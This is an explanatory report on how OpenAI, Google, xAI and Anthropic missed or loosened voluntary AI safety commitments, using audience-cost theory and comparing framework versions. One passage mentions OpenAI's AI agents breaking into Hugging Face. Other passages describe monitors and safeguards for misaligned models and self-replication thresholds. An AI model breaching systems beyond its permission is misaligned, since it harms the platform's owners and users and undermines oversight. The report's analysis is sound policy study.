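# What Happened After AI Companies Weakened Their Safety Commitments

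## What would it mean for a broken safety promise to cost a company something?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since 2023 they have made safety commitments, which are public statements that a company will take or avoid certain actions to limit the risks of its AI. Many of these commitments are in a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on how it tests models for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it will apply at each level of capability. One such dangerous capability is giving useful help with building a biological weapon. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December.

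Companies have weakened some of these commitments, either by missing them or by loosening them. A company misses a commitment when it leaves the text in place but carries it out late or not at all, as OpenAI did with a pledge of computing power for safety research. It loosens one when it rewrites the text to require less, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause if safeguards fell behind capabilities. Most of these commitments were not legally binding when the companies made them, so apart from its leaders' convictions, a company's main reason to keep one was the expectation that weakening it would harm the company.

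### The promises the companies made together

Besides their own frameworks, the companies signed two joint sets of promises. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to one set at the White House on July 21, 2023. *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (Jones Day, a law firm, 2023) counts eight pledges and describes them as non-binding. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (Davis Wright Tremaine, also a law firm, 2023) lists the main ones as new security testing, protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy), watermarks for AI-generated audio and images, and public reports on each system's abilities and limits. The White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, says the administration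 was also developing an executive order and would pursue legislation.

The other set dates from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where 16 companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, agreed to go further. According to the UK Government, companies that had not yet published a safety framework would do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and every company would name the level of risk it considered intolerable. The strongest clause in the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below that level.

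The companies set the safety thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and they also judge whether a model has crossed one. That makes it hard for an outsider to tell when a company has broken its word.

### Audience costs

The best-developed theory of why a promise might bind without a court comes from the study of war. A government that threatens to fight may not be believed, because it's easy to make a threat without meaning it. The economist Thomas Schelling's answer was that a state can make itself believed by tying its own hands, so that it can't easily back out later. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces this idea to the 1950s.

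*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) proposed that the public can hold leaders to their threats. In Fearon's model, two leaders face each other in a war of attrition, and at every moment each can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, a penalty from the public at home that grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. Once the crisis has begun, visible differences in military strength have no direct effect on who backs down. The leader who would suffer the larger audience cost is less likely to do so, and the threat is credible because the other side can work this out too.

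*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) later distinguished two ways leaders can make others believe them. A leader can tie his hands, creating a cost he bears only if he fails to follow through. Or he can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, which takes money he can't recover whatever happens next. In the model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although doing so brings a greater risk of war.

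CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applied the distinction to AI in 2023. Its researchers classified a public commitment to test models as tying hands, and a large investment in testing facilities as sunk costs. By that classification, a frontier safety framework is mostly a case of tying hands. Publishing it costs little, and its value as a signal depends on someone being willing to punish the company for backing away from it. If nobody is, outsiders learn very little from reading it, though the company's staff may still follow it.

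### What people do when a leader backs down

For more than a decade, the theory had almost no direct evidence. Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) supplied some through survey experiments, and his *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (2009) describes one of them in more detail. A representative sample of 1,127 American adults read about a country that sends its army to take over a neighbor. Half read that the US president stayed out of it, and the other half read that the president made a threat and then did nothing. The invader ended up in control in both stories, so any difference in opinion had to come from the empty threat.

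Among people who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of the president's handling of the situation, compared with 33% of those who read that he stayed out. The gap of 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22) is the audience cost. Tomz and three students then put nearly the same story to British members of Parliament and asked how British voters would react. Of the MPs who got the empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those who got the other version. Only 47 MPs took part, so the exact figures are rough. But these politicians did expect a penalty, which matters because a penalty deters only if the person making the decision expects it.

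A president's military threat is a promise to act, but some of the most important AI safety commitments are promises not to train or release a model until certain safeguards exist. Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), tested both kinds of promise on 2,226 Americans recruited online. They also told some participants that the president had changed course because of new information and that military experts agreed.

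| What the president said | What the president did | Approval, no reason given | Approval, new information cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% | not tested |
| The US will send forces | Did nothing | 29% | 65% |
| The US will send forces | Sent forces | 53% | not tested |
| The US will stay out | Sent forces | 41% | 51% |

Breaking the threat lowered approval by 22 points, and breaking the promise to refrain lowered it by 12. One explanation Levy and colleagues suggest is that people hear "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now", and so don't see a later reversal as a plain contradiction. If this carries over to AI companies, a broken promise to hold back a model would draw a milder reaction than a broken promise to do something specific by a set date.

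The last column matters more for AI companies. When the president cited new information, the penalty for breaking the promise to refrain shrank to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The president who dropped his threat became more popular than the one who had never made it. Levy and colleagues took this part of the design from an earlier experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in which 33% approved of a president who stayed out from the start and 39% approved of one who threatened, received new information and backed down. That 6-point gap was not statistically significant, but the penalty had disappeared. A company that loosens a commitment can nearly always offer a similar reason, such as new science or a change in what rivals are doing, and sometimes the reason will be true. The experiments don't show how people react when they doubt the reason,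 because participants had only the story they were given.

### Reasons to doubt that the penalty is large

Survey answers also don't commit respondents to anything. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders rarely made threats clear enough to commit them. Publics cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched an earlier speech, and they cared about national honor whether or not anyone had issued a threat. The authoritarian governments being threatened didn't reason about the other side's voters as the theory requires. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that had opposed a fight punished its leader for failing to start one. The Suez crisis of 1956 involved the clearest ultimatum in their set, and they classify it as a case in which the leader backed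 down and his public did not punish him.

They object that the experiments use surveys, which put the broken threat directly in front of the reader, as news coverage may not. They also note that leaders can explain away a broken threat by saying that the event was not the type it covered, that some lesser action already fulfilled it, or that circumstances have changed. Vague wording makes all of these claims easier to make.

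Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz showed that backing down has a political cost but did not compare it with the cost of going to war. A leader who would lose 16 points by backing down may lose more by fighting. A company likewise has to weigh the anger over a broken promise against the expense of keeping it.

### From presidents to companies

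Parts of the theory apply well to a company's safety promise. The promise is public, everyone knows who made it, and the company benefits when people believe it, for example when a lawmaker decides that a new rule can wait. The people listening also control things the company needs. Engineers can leave, customers can cancel, investors can sell and legislators can pass a law.

But a company's audiences respond in different ways and for different reasons, whereas voters all share one crude way to respond, the next election, and use it on the same day. Many customers have also never read a safety framework, and Chaudoin (2012) gives some reason to expect weak reactions even from those who have. In his experiment on trade agreements, people with no view on trade reacted to learning that their leader had broken an agreement, but people who already favored or opposed trade barely did. By analogy,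 someone who already distrusts AI companies, or already loves the product, may not react much when a company drops a commitment.

Safety commitments also differ in kind from the threats presidents make. Snyder and Borghard note that the literature mostly deals with threats issued in the middle of a crisis and sets aside commitments made well in advance. Nearly all safety commitments were made well in advance, for models that did not yet exist. A company can also publish a new version of its framework with a promise removed, which a president cannot do with a speech already given, and readers have to compare the two versions to see what was removed.

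People may also not notice that a company has broken its promise. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs need a free press, since voters otherwise can't reliably learn how a leader's foreign policy turned out. Outsiders can at least see when an army stays in its barracks, but they can't see how a company divides its computing power between safety research and products unless an insider tells them.

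### A simple model

All of this fits into one comparison. Let B be what the company gains by retreating: earlier revenue, saved computing power, staff time. Let A be the penalty if its audiences notice and act, and p the chance that they do. A company that cares only about money retreats when

B > p × A

This is similar to the choice Tomz describes, in which a leader compares the losses from fighting with the domestic penalty for yielding, except that here the penalty is uncertain.

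The numbers in this example are invented. A company has promised not to release a model until it finishes a set of security measures. Releasing now, without them, would bring in an extra $200 million. The company would lose $1 billion if big customers and senior researchers took the breach seriously, but it thinks there is only a 10% chance of that. The expected loss is 0.1 × $1 billion = $100 million, so it releases. If a journalist is following the matter closely and the chance rises to 30%, the expected loss becomes $300 million and the company waits. If the company also finds a plausible account of why the security measures are out of date, and this halves the potential loss to $500 million, the expected loss drops to $150 million and the company releases after all.

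In that example, attention changed p and a good excuse changed A, but nobody's opinion of AI risk changed. B can also outweigh both of them. If an early release were worth $2 billion, a certain penalty of $1 billion would not stop it. A retreat can therefore bring a large penalty and still be the profitable choice, so a company's decision to go ahead doesn't show that the penalty was zero.

### The penalties that nobody sees

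The model also shows why looking up what happened to companies that retreated gives a biased answer. Suppose a company would gain $200 million from dropping any one of ten commitments, with a 50% chance each time of being caught and punished. The penalty rises in steps of $100 million, from $100 million for the first commitment to $1 billion for the tenth. The company drops a commitment when half the penalty is less than $200 million, so it drops the first three and keeps the other seven.

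The threat of punishment kept companies from breaking seven of the ten promises, but a researcher who studies only the three retreats would miss this. She would find an average expected penalty of $100 million, compared with $275 million over all ten, and conclude that broken promises are cheap.

*Looking for Audience Costs* (Schultz, 2001) shows formally that observed cases understate the average audience cost for governments, because whether a leader incurs one depends on how large it would be. According to *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), some researchers call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science. *Going Private* (Baum, 2004) argues that presidents often avoid the risk earlier, by keeping foreign policy out of the public eye when the stakes are modest, even though this gives up extra credibility. A company that fears being held to a promise can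 likewise keep it vague or never make it.

This argument can be taken too far. If the absence of a visible penalty can never count against the theory, the theory explains nothing. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats, and that we can examine what followed. Each deliberate retreat from a commitment suggests that the company expected to gain more than it lost, so if such retreats are common, the expected penalty can't have been prohibitive in most of those cases. Some missed commitments may involve no calculation. If a document comes out late because a team was busy, the delay wasn't chosen for its low penalty, so it is better evidence of the penalty for a breach.

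### Four tests for a real cost

Suppose a company loosens a commitment in March and more customers than usual cancel in April. Four tests help tell a penalty from a coincidence.

Timing is the easiest to check. The cancellations have to come reasonably soon after the news of the change, because customers can't react to an edit that nobody has noticed. Passing this test proves little by itself, because other things are usually happening at a frontier developer in the same month. A price rise or a rival's new model would be a confounder, another event that could explain the cancellations.

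If customers say they left over the safety commitment, that is better evidence of why they left than the date alone, although people do give respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. Their specific objection also matters. Snyder and Borghard insist on separating anger at the inconsistency from dislike of the policy, and somebody who cancels because they think the new model is dangerous might have cancelled even if the company had never promised anything.

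The size of the change has to be compared with the prior trend. Suppose 2% of subscribers cancelled in March and 3% in April. If the rate had already been rising by 0.2 points a month, it would have reached 2.2% in April anyway, leaving only 0.8 points to explain. The trend can also hide a penalty. A company that doubles its revenue after weakening a commitment might have grown even more if it hadn't, just as a strong economy can keep a leader's approval up after an empty threat.

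The last comparison is with a similar developer that kept its commitments. If its cancellations ran 0.5 points above trend in April, something was affecting the whole market, and the weakening can explain only the remaining 0.3 points. With a million subscribers paying $20 a month, that is 3,000 people and $60,000 of monthly revenue. The company in the earlier example stood to gain $200 million. This comparison is the hardest of the four to make because there are only a handful of frontier developers, they differ in size and customers, and several weakened commitments within a few years of each other.

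## Which safety commitments did OpenAI, Google and xAI miss or loosen?

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it, and they hoped to solve the problem within four years. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Compute is the computing power used to train, run and study AI models.

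The pledge is hard to convert into an amount of computing power. "Secured to date" covers only what OpenAI had bought or reserved by July 2023, a limit that readers easily missed. The South China Morning Post presented the effort as taking a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and Leike himself wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", in a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

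The period is unclear too. OpenAI could have meant 20% of its July 2023 chips in each of the four years, or a much smaller amount per year that adds up to 20%. The announcement is also unclear about who would get the compute. Its first paragraph mentions the new team and the 20% in the same sentence, but further down OpenAI calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and expects "many teams to contribute".

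Ten months later OpenAI dissolved the team, in the same week that both of its leaders left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article for Fortune, cites six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for "flex" compute, the extra capacity available to researchers between budget rounds, managers routinely refused. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

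The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman and Altman returned within days. One said the problems had been there from the start. One also said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions.

### How much was 20%?

An example with invented numbers shows how much the readings differ. Suppose OpenAI had secured 50,000 chips by July 2023, and its total then doubled every year, to 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000. A chip-year is one chip running for a year.

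| Reading of the pledge | Chip-years in year 1 | Chip-years over four years |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the July 2023 chips, every year | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 5% of the July 2023 chips, every year | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 1% of them for three years, then 17% | 500 | 10,000 |
| A fifth of all OpenAI's chips as the total grows | 10,000 | 150,000 |

The first three readings are close to ones that Kahn's source said the team had to guess between. The last is what a casual reader of the 2023 headlines would have understood, and it is 15 times as large as the smallest.

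In 2026 the New Yorker reported that the team had received around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of the investigation. If that is a share of the July 2023 chips, the team in the example would have had 500 to 1,000 chips. That is 5% to 10% of what it was due for the year under the first reading, and 20% to 40% under the second. Only the back-loaded reading fits these figures, and under that reading the team never got the large final allocation because OpenAI dissolved it after ten months.

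OpenAI maintains that it didn't break the pledge. When five US senators asked about it in the summer of 2024, the company replied that it would continue to uphold it. Altman then posted that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV reported. On this account, the Superalignment team had no special claim to the compute, so refusing its requests didn't violate the pledge.

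OpenAI is right that the 2023 text did not reserve the compute for one team, but it did reserve it for one problem, superintelligence alignment. OpenAI also described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT. Counting all safety work toward the 20% changes the promise and makes it very easy to keep. In the example, a company that promised 10,000 chip-years in total could keep that promise entirely in the fourth year, with 2.5% of the chips it had by then. OpenAI may well be past that point. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring of OpenAI's models has a compute overhead of about 20%. Monitoring is safety work, but it isn't the research that OpenAI set up the team to do.

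The four years end in July 2027, so on the most literal reading OpenAI still has time. It's fair to say that OpenAI missed the commitment to the team as the team understood it, then loosened the rest by explaining it differently, without having to edit the original announcement.

### The Preparedness Framework before and after April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is dated December 18, 2023. On April 15, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), so readers can compare the two texts.

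| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Only models at "medium" risk or below after safeguards | Models with High capability too, once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Further development | Only models at "high" risk or below after safeguards | Halt at Critical capability until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Persuasion | Tracked, with four risk levels | Outside the framework |
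| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before any deployment with a plausible chance of crossing a new threshold, and during development if forecasts point to severe risk |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors will check the evaluations | Outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, "when available and feasible" |
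| Emergency drills | Recommended at least yearly | Deprioritized |
| Unsafe release by a rival | No provision | OpenAI may reduce its safeguards, on conditions |
| Models acting against their developers' intentions | One sentence | A set of safeguards, some of which apply to internal use |

The change to OpenAI's release rule is smaller than it looks, because the old rule also let the company release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards brought the remaining risk down to "medium". The new rule changes how the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the 2023 version, it would run the same tests on the model with and without safeguards and compare the scores. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed. The criticism is reasonable, because a model trained to refuse will do badly on a test about building weapons even if a clever prompt would still draw out the knowledge.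 The new version instead calls for evidence on each safeguard, such as how well it holds up against people paid to break it. As a result, there is no longer a score that has to fall below a set line. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own staff, judges whether the risk is "sufficiently" small, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule it. Leadership also made the final decision under the 2023 version, subject to the board.

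OpenAI also dropped the labels "low" and "medium", saying they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That explanation is odd, because "medium" had been the limit for release. The change itself is defensible, since "medium or below" means the same as "below high" and the High threshold remains. But outsiders lost a way to see a model's risk rising before it reaches High.

### Persuasion

The clearest removal is OpenAI's persuasion category, which included tests of deception and social engineering. In 2023 the company defined "medium" risk as the ability to write content about as persuasive as a typical human's, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper. "High" risk meant matching a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI said "could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes". At "critical" risk, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

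Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" on the category by the time the company removed it. A "high" rating, one step up, would have blocked a model's release until safeguards lowered the risk. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI expected a model to reach "high" soon, though it does give some reason for suspicion.

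OpenAI's stated reason is that persuasion doesn't fit the framework's new criteria. A tracked risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that slowly shifts voters' beliefs would have trouble meeting that definition, however harmful it was. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will address persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI therefore still works on the problem, but it no longer ties the decision to release a model to a persuasion test result. Fortune (2025) described the change as a move from mandatory testing to voluntary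 consideration.

### The clause about rivals

OpenAI also wrote in the new version that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

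The reasoning is that withholding help with a biological weapon from OpenAI's customers prevents less harm if anyone can already get the same help from a competitor's model. The conditions are also stricter than the phrase "may adjust" suggests on its own. But the requirement to be safer than the rival only obliges OpenAI to be safer than the most careless company in the market. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 40%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be comfortably more protective. Only the condition on overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself assesses whether that condition is met.

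Competitors' releases can affect OpenAI's safeguards in a second way, which has received less attention. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have released. OpenAI does not require itself to acknowledge this step publicly. A competitor's release could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards in a normal approval, without OpenAI formally using the clause.

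### Changes to testing, and what got stricter

The 2023 version tied testing to training, with OpenAI testing as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute (raw computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. The 2025 version ties testing mainly to deployment. A model distilled or fine-tuned from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have jumped.

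OpenAI says that advances in reasoning now let it improve models with less new training, so it releases them more often and needs tests that can keep up. Every covered model undergoes automated "scalable evaluations", and the Safety Advisory Group can also request "deep dives" with human experts. This is a reasonable response to faster releases, but it makes the slower, more expensive tests discretionary. Outside audits, which the 2023 version promised without qualification, are now discretionary too.

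The 2025 version is stricter than the 2023 version in some ways. The old "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any system could do. The new one requires this only in many well-defended critical systems, so a model reaches it sooner. For biological weapons, the company now measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so the threshold doesn't rise as AI systems in general become more useful. However, the 2023 version rated helping an expert develop any new threat as "High", while the 2025 version counts this help only if the new threat is highly dangerous, and only at the Critical level.

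The largest improvement is in the treatment of misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The 2025 version lists ways to argue that such a model can't cause severe harm, for example because a monitor reviews everything it does or because it has no internet access. It also requires safeguards before OpenAI uses a model with High cybersecurity capability at large scale inside the company, where no public release would trigger a check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside comparison of the two versions, calls this much better than the single sentence in the old one and finds the new structure more sensible. It also criticizes the document for rarely specifying how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about the safeguards, but the rules on halting development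 at the Critical level are more definite than anything else in the document.

### The first Critical model

In April 2025, OpenAI said it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Two weeks earlier, Constantin had reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Astra was then close to the threshold, and OpenAI's AI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The September announcement still links to the April 2025 post when it mentions the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI published no new version in between, it did not follow through on what it expected to do, though "we expect to" is weaker than a promise.

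The stronger test is OpenAI's rule to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI describes such safeguards in the September announcement, but the rule required them to exist before development continued past the threshold. Because the announcement came afterwards, it doesn't show whether they did.

The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework made a dedicated Preparedness team responsible for monitoring and for a monthly report to leadership and the board. OpenAI broke up the team in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. OpenAI disputes that account and describes the change as streamlining.

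In May 2026, OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties under California's AI transparency law and the EU AI Act. It covers harmful manipulation, so part of what OpenAI removed from its voluntary framework is now in a document written to satisfy regulators. When announcing the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

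### Late and missing documents

Frontier developers usually publish a system card or model card with each major model, describing the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. Public reporting was one of the White House commitments of July 2023. In its April 2025 post, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release".

Model cards are easier to check than compute budgets because the release dates of both the model and its card are public. The table shows the best-known lapses of 2025, including one involving a safety framework.

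| Document | Due or model released | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Deep Research system card | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 system card | April 14, 2025 | Never | Not applicable |
| xAI, final safety framework | May 10, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 102 days |
| xAI, Grok 4 model card | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |

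Deep Research is a tool that browses the web and writes long reports. OpenAI first sold it to subscribers on its most expensive plan and published its system card on the day it extended access to its other paying customers. OpenAI said in the card that it had finished its safety tests before the first launch. If so, the delay affected only what outsiders knew. The delay still mattered because OpenAI also warned in the card that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and subscribers had been using the tool for three weeks before the public could read the warning.

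Google said it had not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March because that version was "experimental". It said it had tested the model and would publish a card once the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model, and within days it was available for free. A company that waits for general availability to publish a model card can delay it for as long as it labels the model experimental. Google published the card before removing the label, but after journalists had asked about it.

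OpenAI said that GPT-4.1, a model aimed mainly at software developers, needed no card because it was "not a frontier model". The company later argued that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than o3, which it had already documented, and it put some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a web page in May. This defense is stronger than Google's. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then released. OpenAI's promise to publish with each "frontier" release also came one day after GPT-4.1 and wouldn't have covered it under the company's definition. Whether the missing card counts as a missed commitment depends almost entirely on the definition of "frontier", which OpenAI set for itself at the time.

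xAI's case is less ambiguous. Its Seoul commitment gave it until the February 2025 summit to publish a safety framework. It arrived there with a draft that applied to unspecified future models, and said it would release a revised version within three months. May 10 passed with no new version and no public explanation. The company released Grok 4 in July, still without a final framework or a card, and published both on the same day in August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, had said in July that the company did test Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. That answers the charge that xAI hadn't tested the model, but readers had no results to look at for six weeks.

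The companies were willing to release a product before the paperwork was ready, but three weeks is not a long time, and none of these dates shows that a company skipped a test. xAI's framework is the only item in the table with a deadline the company had set for itself, and xAI missed it by more than three months.

### Scores on the White House commitments

These cases all came to light because somebody complained, so they are a poor sample of how well companies keep their commitments. To be more systematic, Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. They answered every question for all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, which produced 480 scores. Two of the researchers scored each one independently and agreed 75.6% of the time. The whole group discussed the scores on which they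 disagreed.

OpenAI came first, with 25 of the 30 points.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 66.7% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53.3% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13.3% |

xAI isn't on the list because it never signed. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69.0%, and the eight that followed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises simply matched the first group's existing business better. If that is right, a high score doesn't show that the promise changed what the company did.

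Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven scored zero, and none earned more than two of the three available points. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but with those individual scores it can't be higher than 20.8%, so 17% must be the correct figure. Companies scored best on watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content, averaging 92.2%, but that average is inflated because half of them don't make audio or image models and got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 83.9%.

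The study measures disclosure. Wang and colleagues used only material that the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports. A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it gets no credit for it. A company also keeps its point for a commitment if it contradicts that commitment elsewhere. Meta, for instance, got credit for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

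These rules help explain how OpenAI came first seven months after Kahn's article about the refused compute. The article was a news report, so it couldn't count against the company, and OpenAI got its point for advancing AI safety research. It didn't get the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, which required a company to name such a team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

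## What did Anthropic change in its scaling policy, and why?

Anthropic published nine versions of its RSP between September 2023 and July 2026. It keeps the old versions online and logs the main changes, so outsiders can check how the policy changed, while they can't check OpenAI's computing budget this way.

### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic modeled the policy on biosafety levels, the scale laboratories use to match their precautions to the germs they handle. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) did the same for AI models. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 called for stricter protection against misuse and against theft of model weights.

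Each level required Anthropic to have matching safeguards in place if a model reached a certain ability. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's submission to the British government, describes the company as "unilaterally adopting" the policy and calls this pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of it.

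The rule works only if tests catch a dangerous ability before a model fully has it. Anthropic promised to test every three months and each time effective compute grew fourfold. It also promised a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the level where its tests would trigger a warning and the level where the danger would appear. For example, if a dangerous ability appears at 600 units, the tests should trigger a warning at 100. A model at 99 units would pass, but the next test would come by 396 units, well before the model reached 600.

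The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a comparison for the research organization GovAI. The policy's example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version | |
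| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Less frequent tests, fewer fixed rules, new threshold for AI research, wider exception for rivals' behavior | Mostly loosened |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New weapons threshold; promise to define the next level's tests dropped | Mixed |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers insiders with access to model weights | Loosened |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Pause commitment removed; Risk Reports and a Roadmap added | Loosened on safeguards, tightened on disclosure |
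| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | AI research threshold reworded; freedom to pause stated | Mostly clarified |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Oversight trust can request outside review | Tightened |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Threshold for new kinds of weapons rewritten | Mixed |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Fewer staff see full reports; Anthropic must disclose redactions | Mixed |

### The lapses of the first year

When Anthropic replaced the first version in October 2024, it also admitted four lapses, which it still lists on its policy page. According to Anthropic (2026), it had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous rule might have required an update. Some tests had omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. In one domain, the company hadn't designed its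 tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. Three days is trivial, but a test that doesn't bring out a model's full capabilities understates the danger, and without the buffer, the arithmetic above no longer guarantees a warning in time.

Anthropic responded to the missing techniques by tracking the gaps, but it responded to the late tests and the missing buffer by changing the rules. Version 2.0 extended the testing interval from three months to six and replaced the buffer with informal forecasts. Anthropic explained that the shorter deadline had made teams test often rather than well, and that the science couldn't support a precise buffer. Both reasons are plausible, but the company still loosened two commitments it had missed.

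Version 2.0 was stricter in one important respect, because it required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was safely below a threshold. If Anthropic couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI that can greatly speed up AI research. But a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer trigger ASL-3, only more testing.

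Anthropic also widened the exception for rivals' behavior. It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. It did not include this change among the eleven notable changes it listed for version 2.0. In the introduction, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it put the exception in a footnote.

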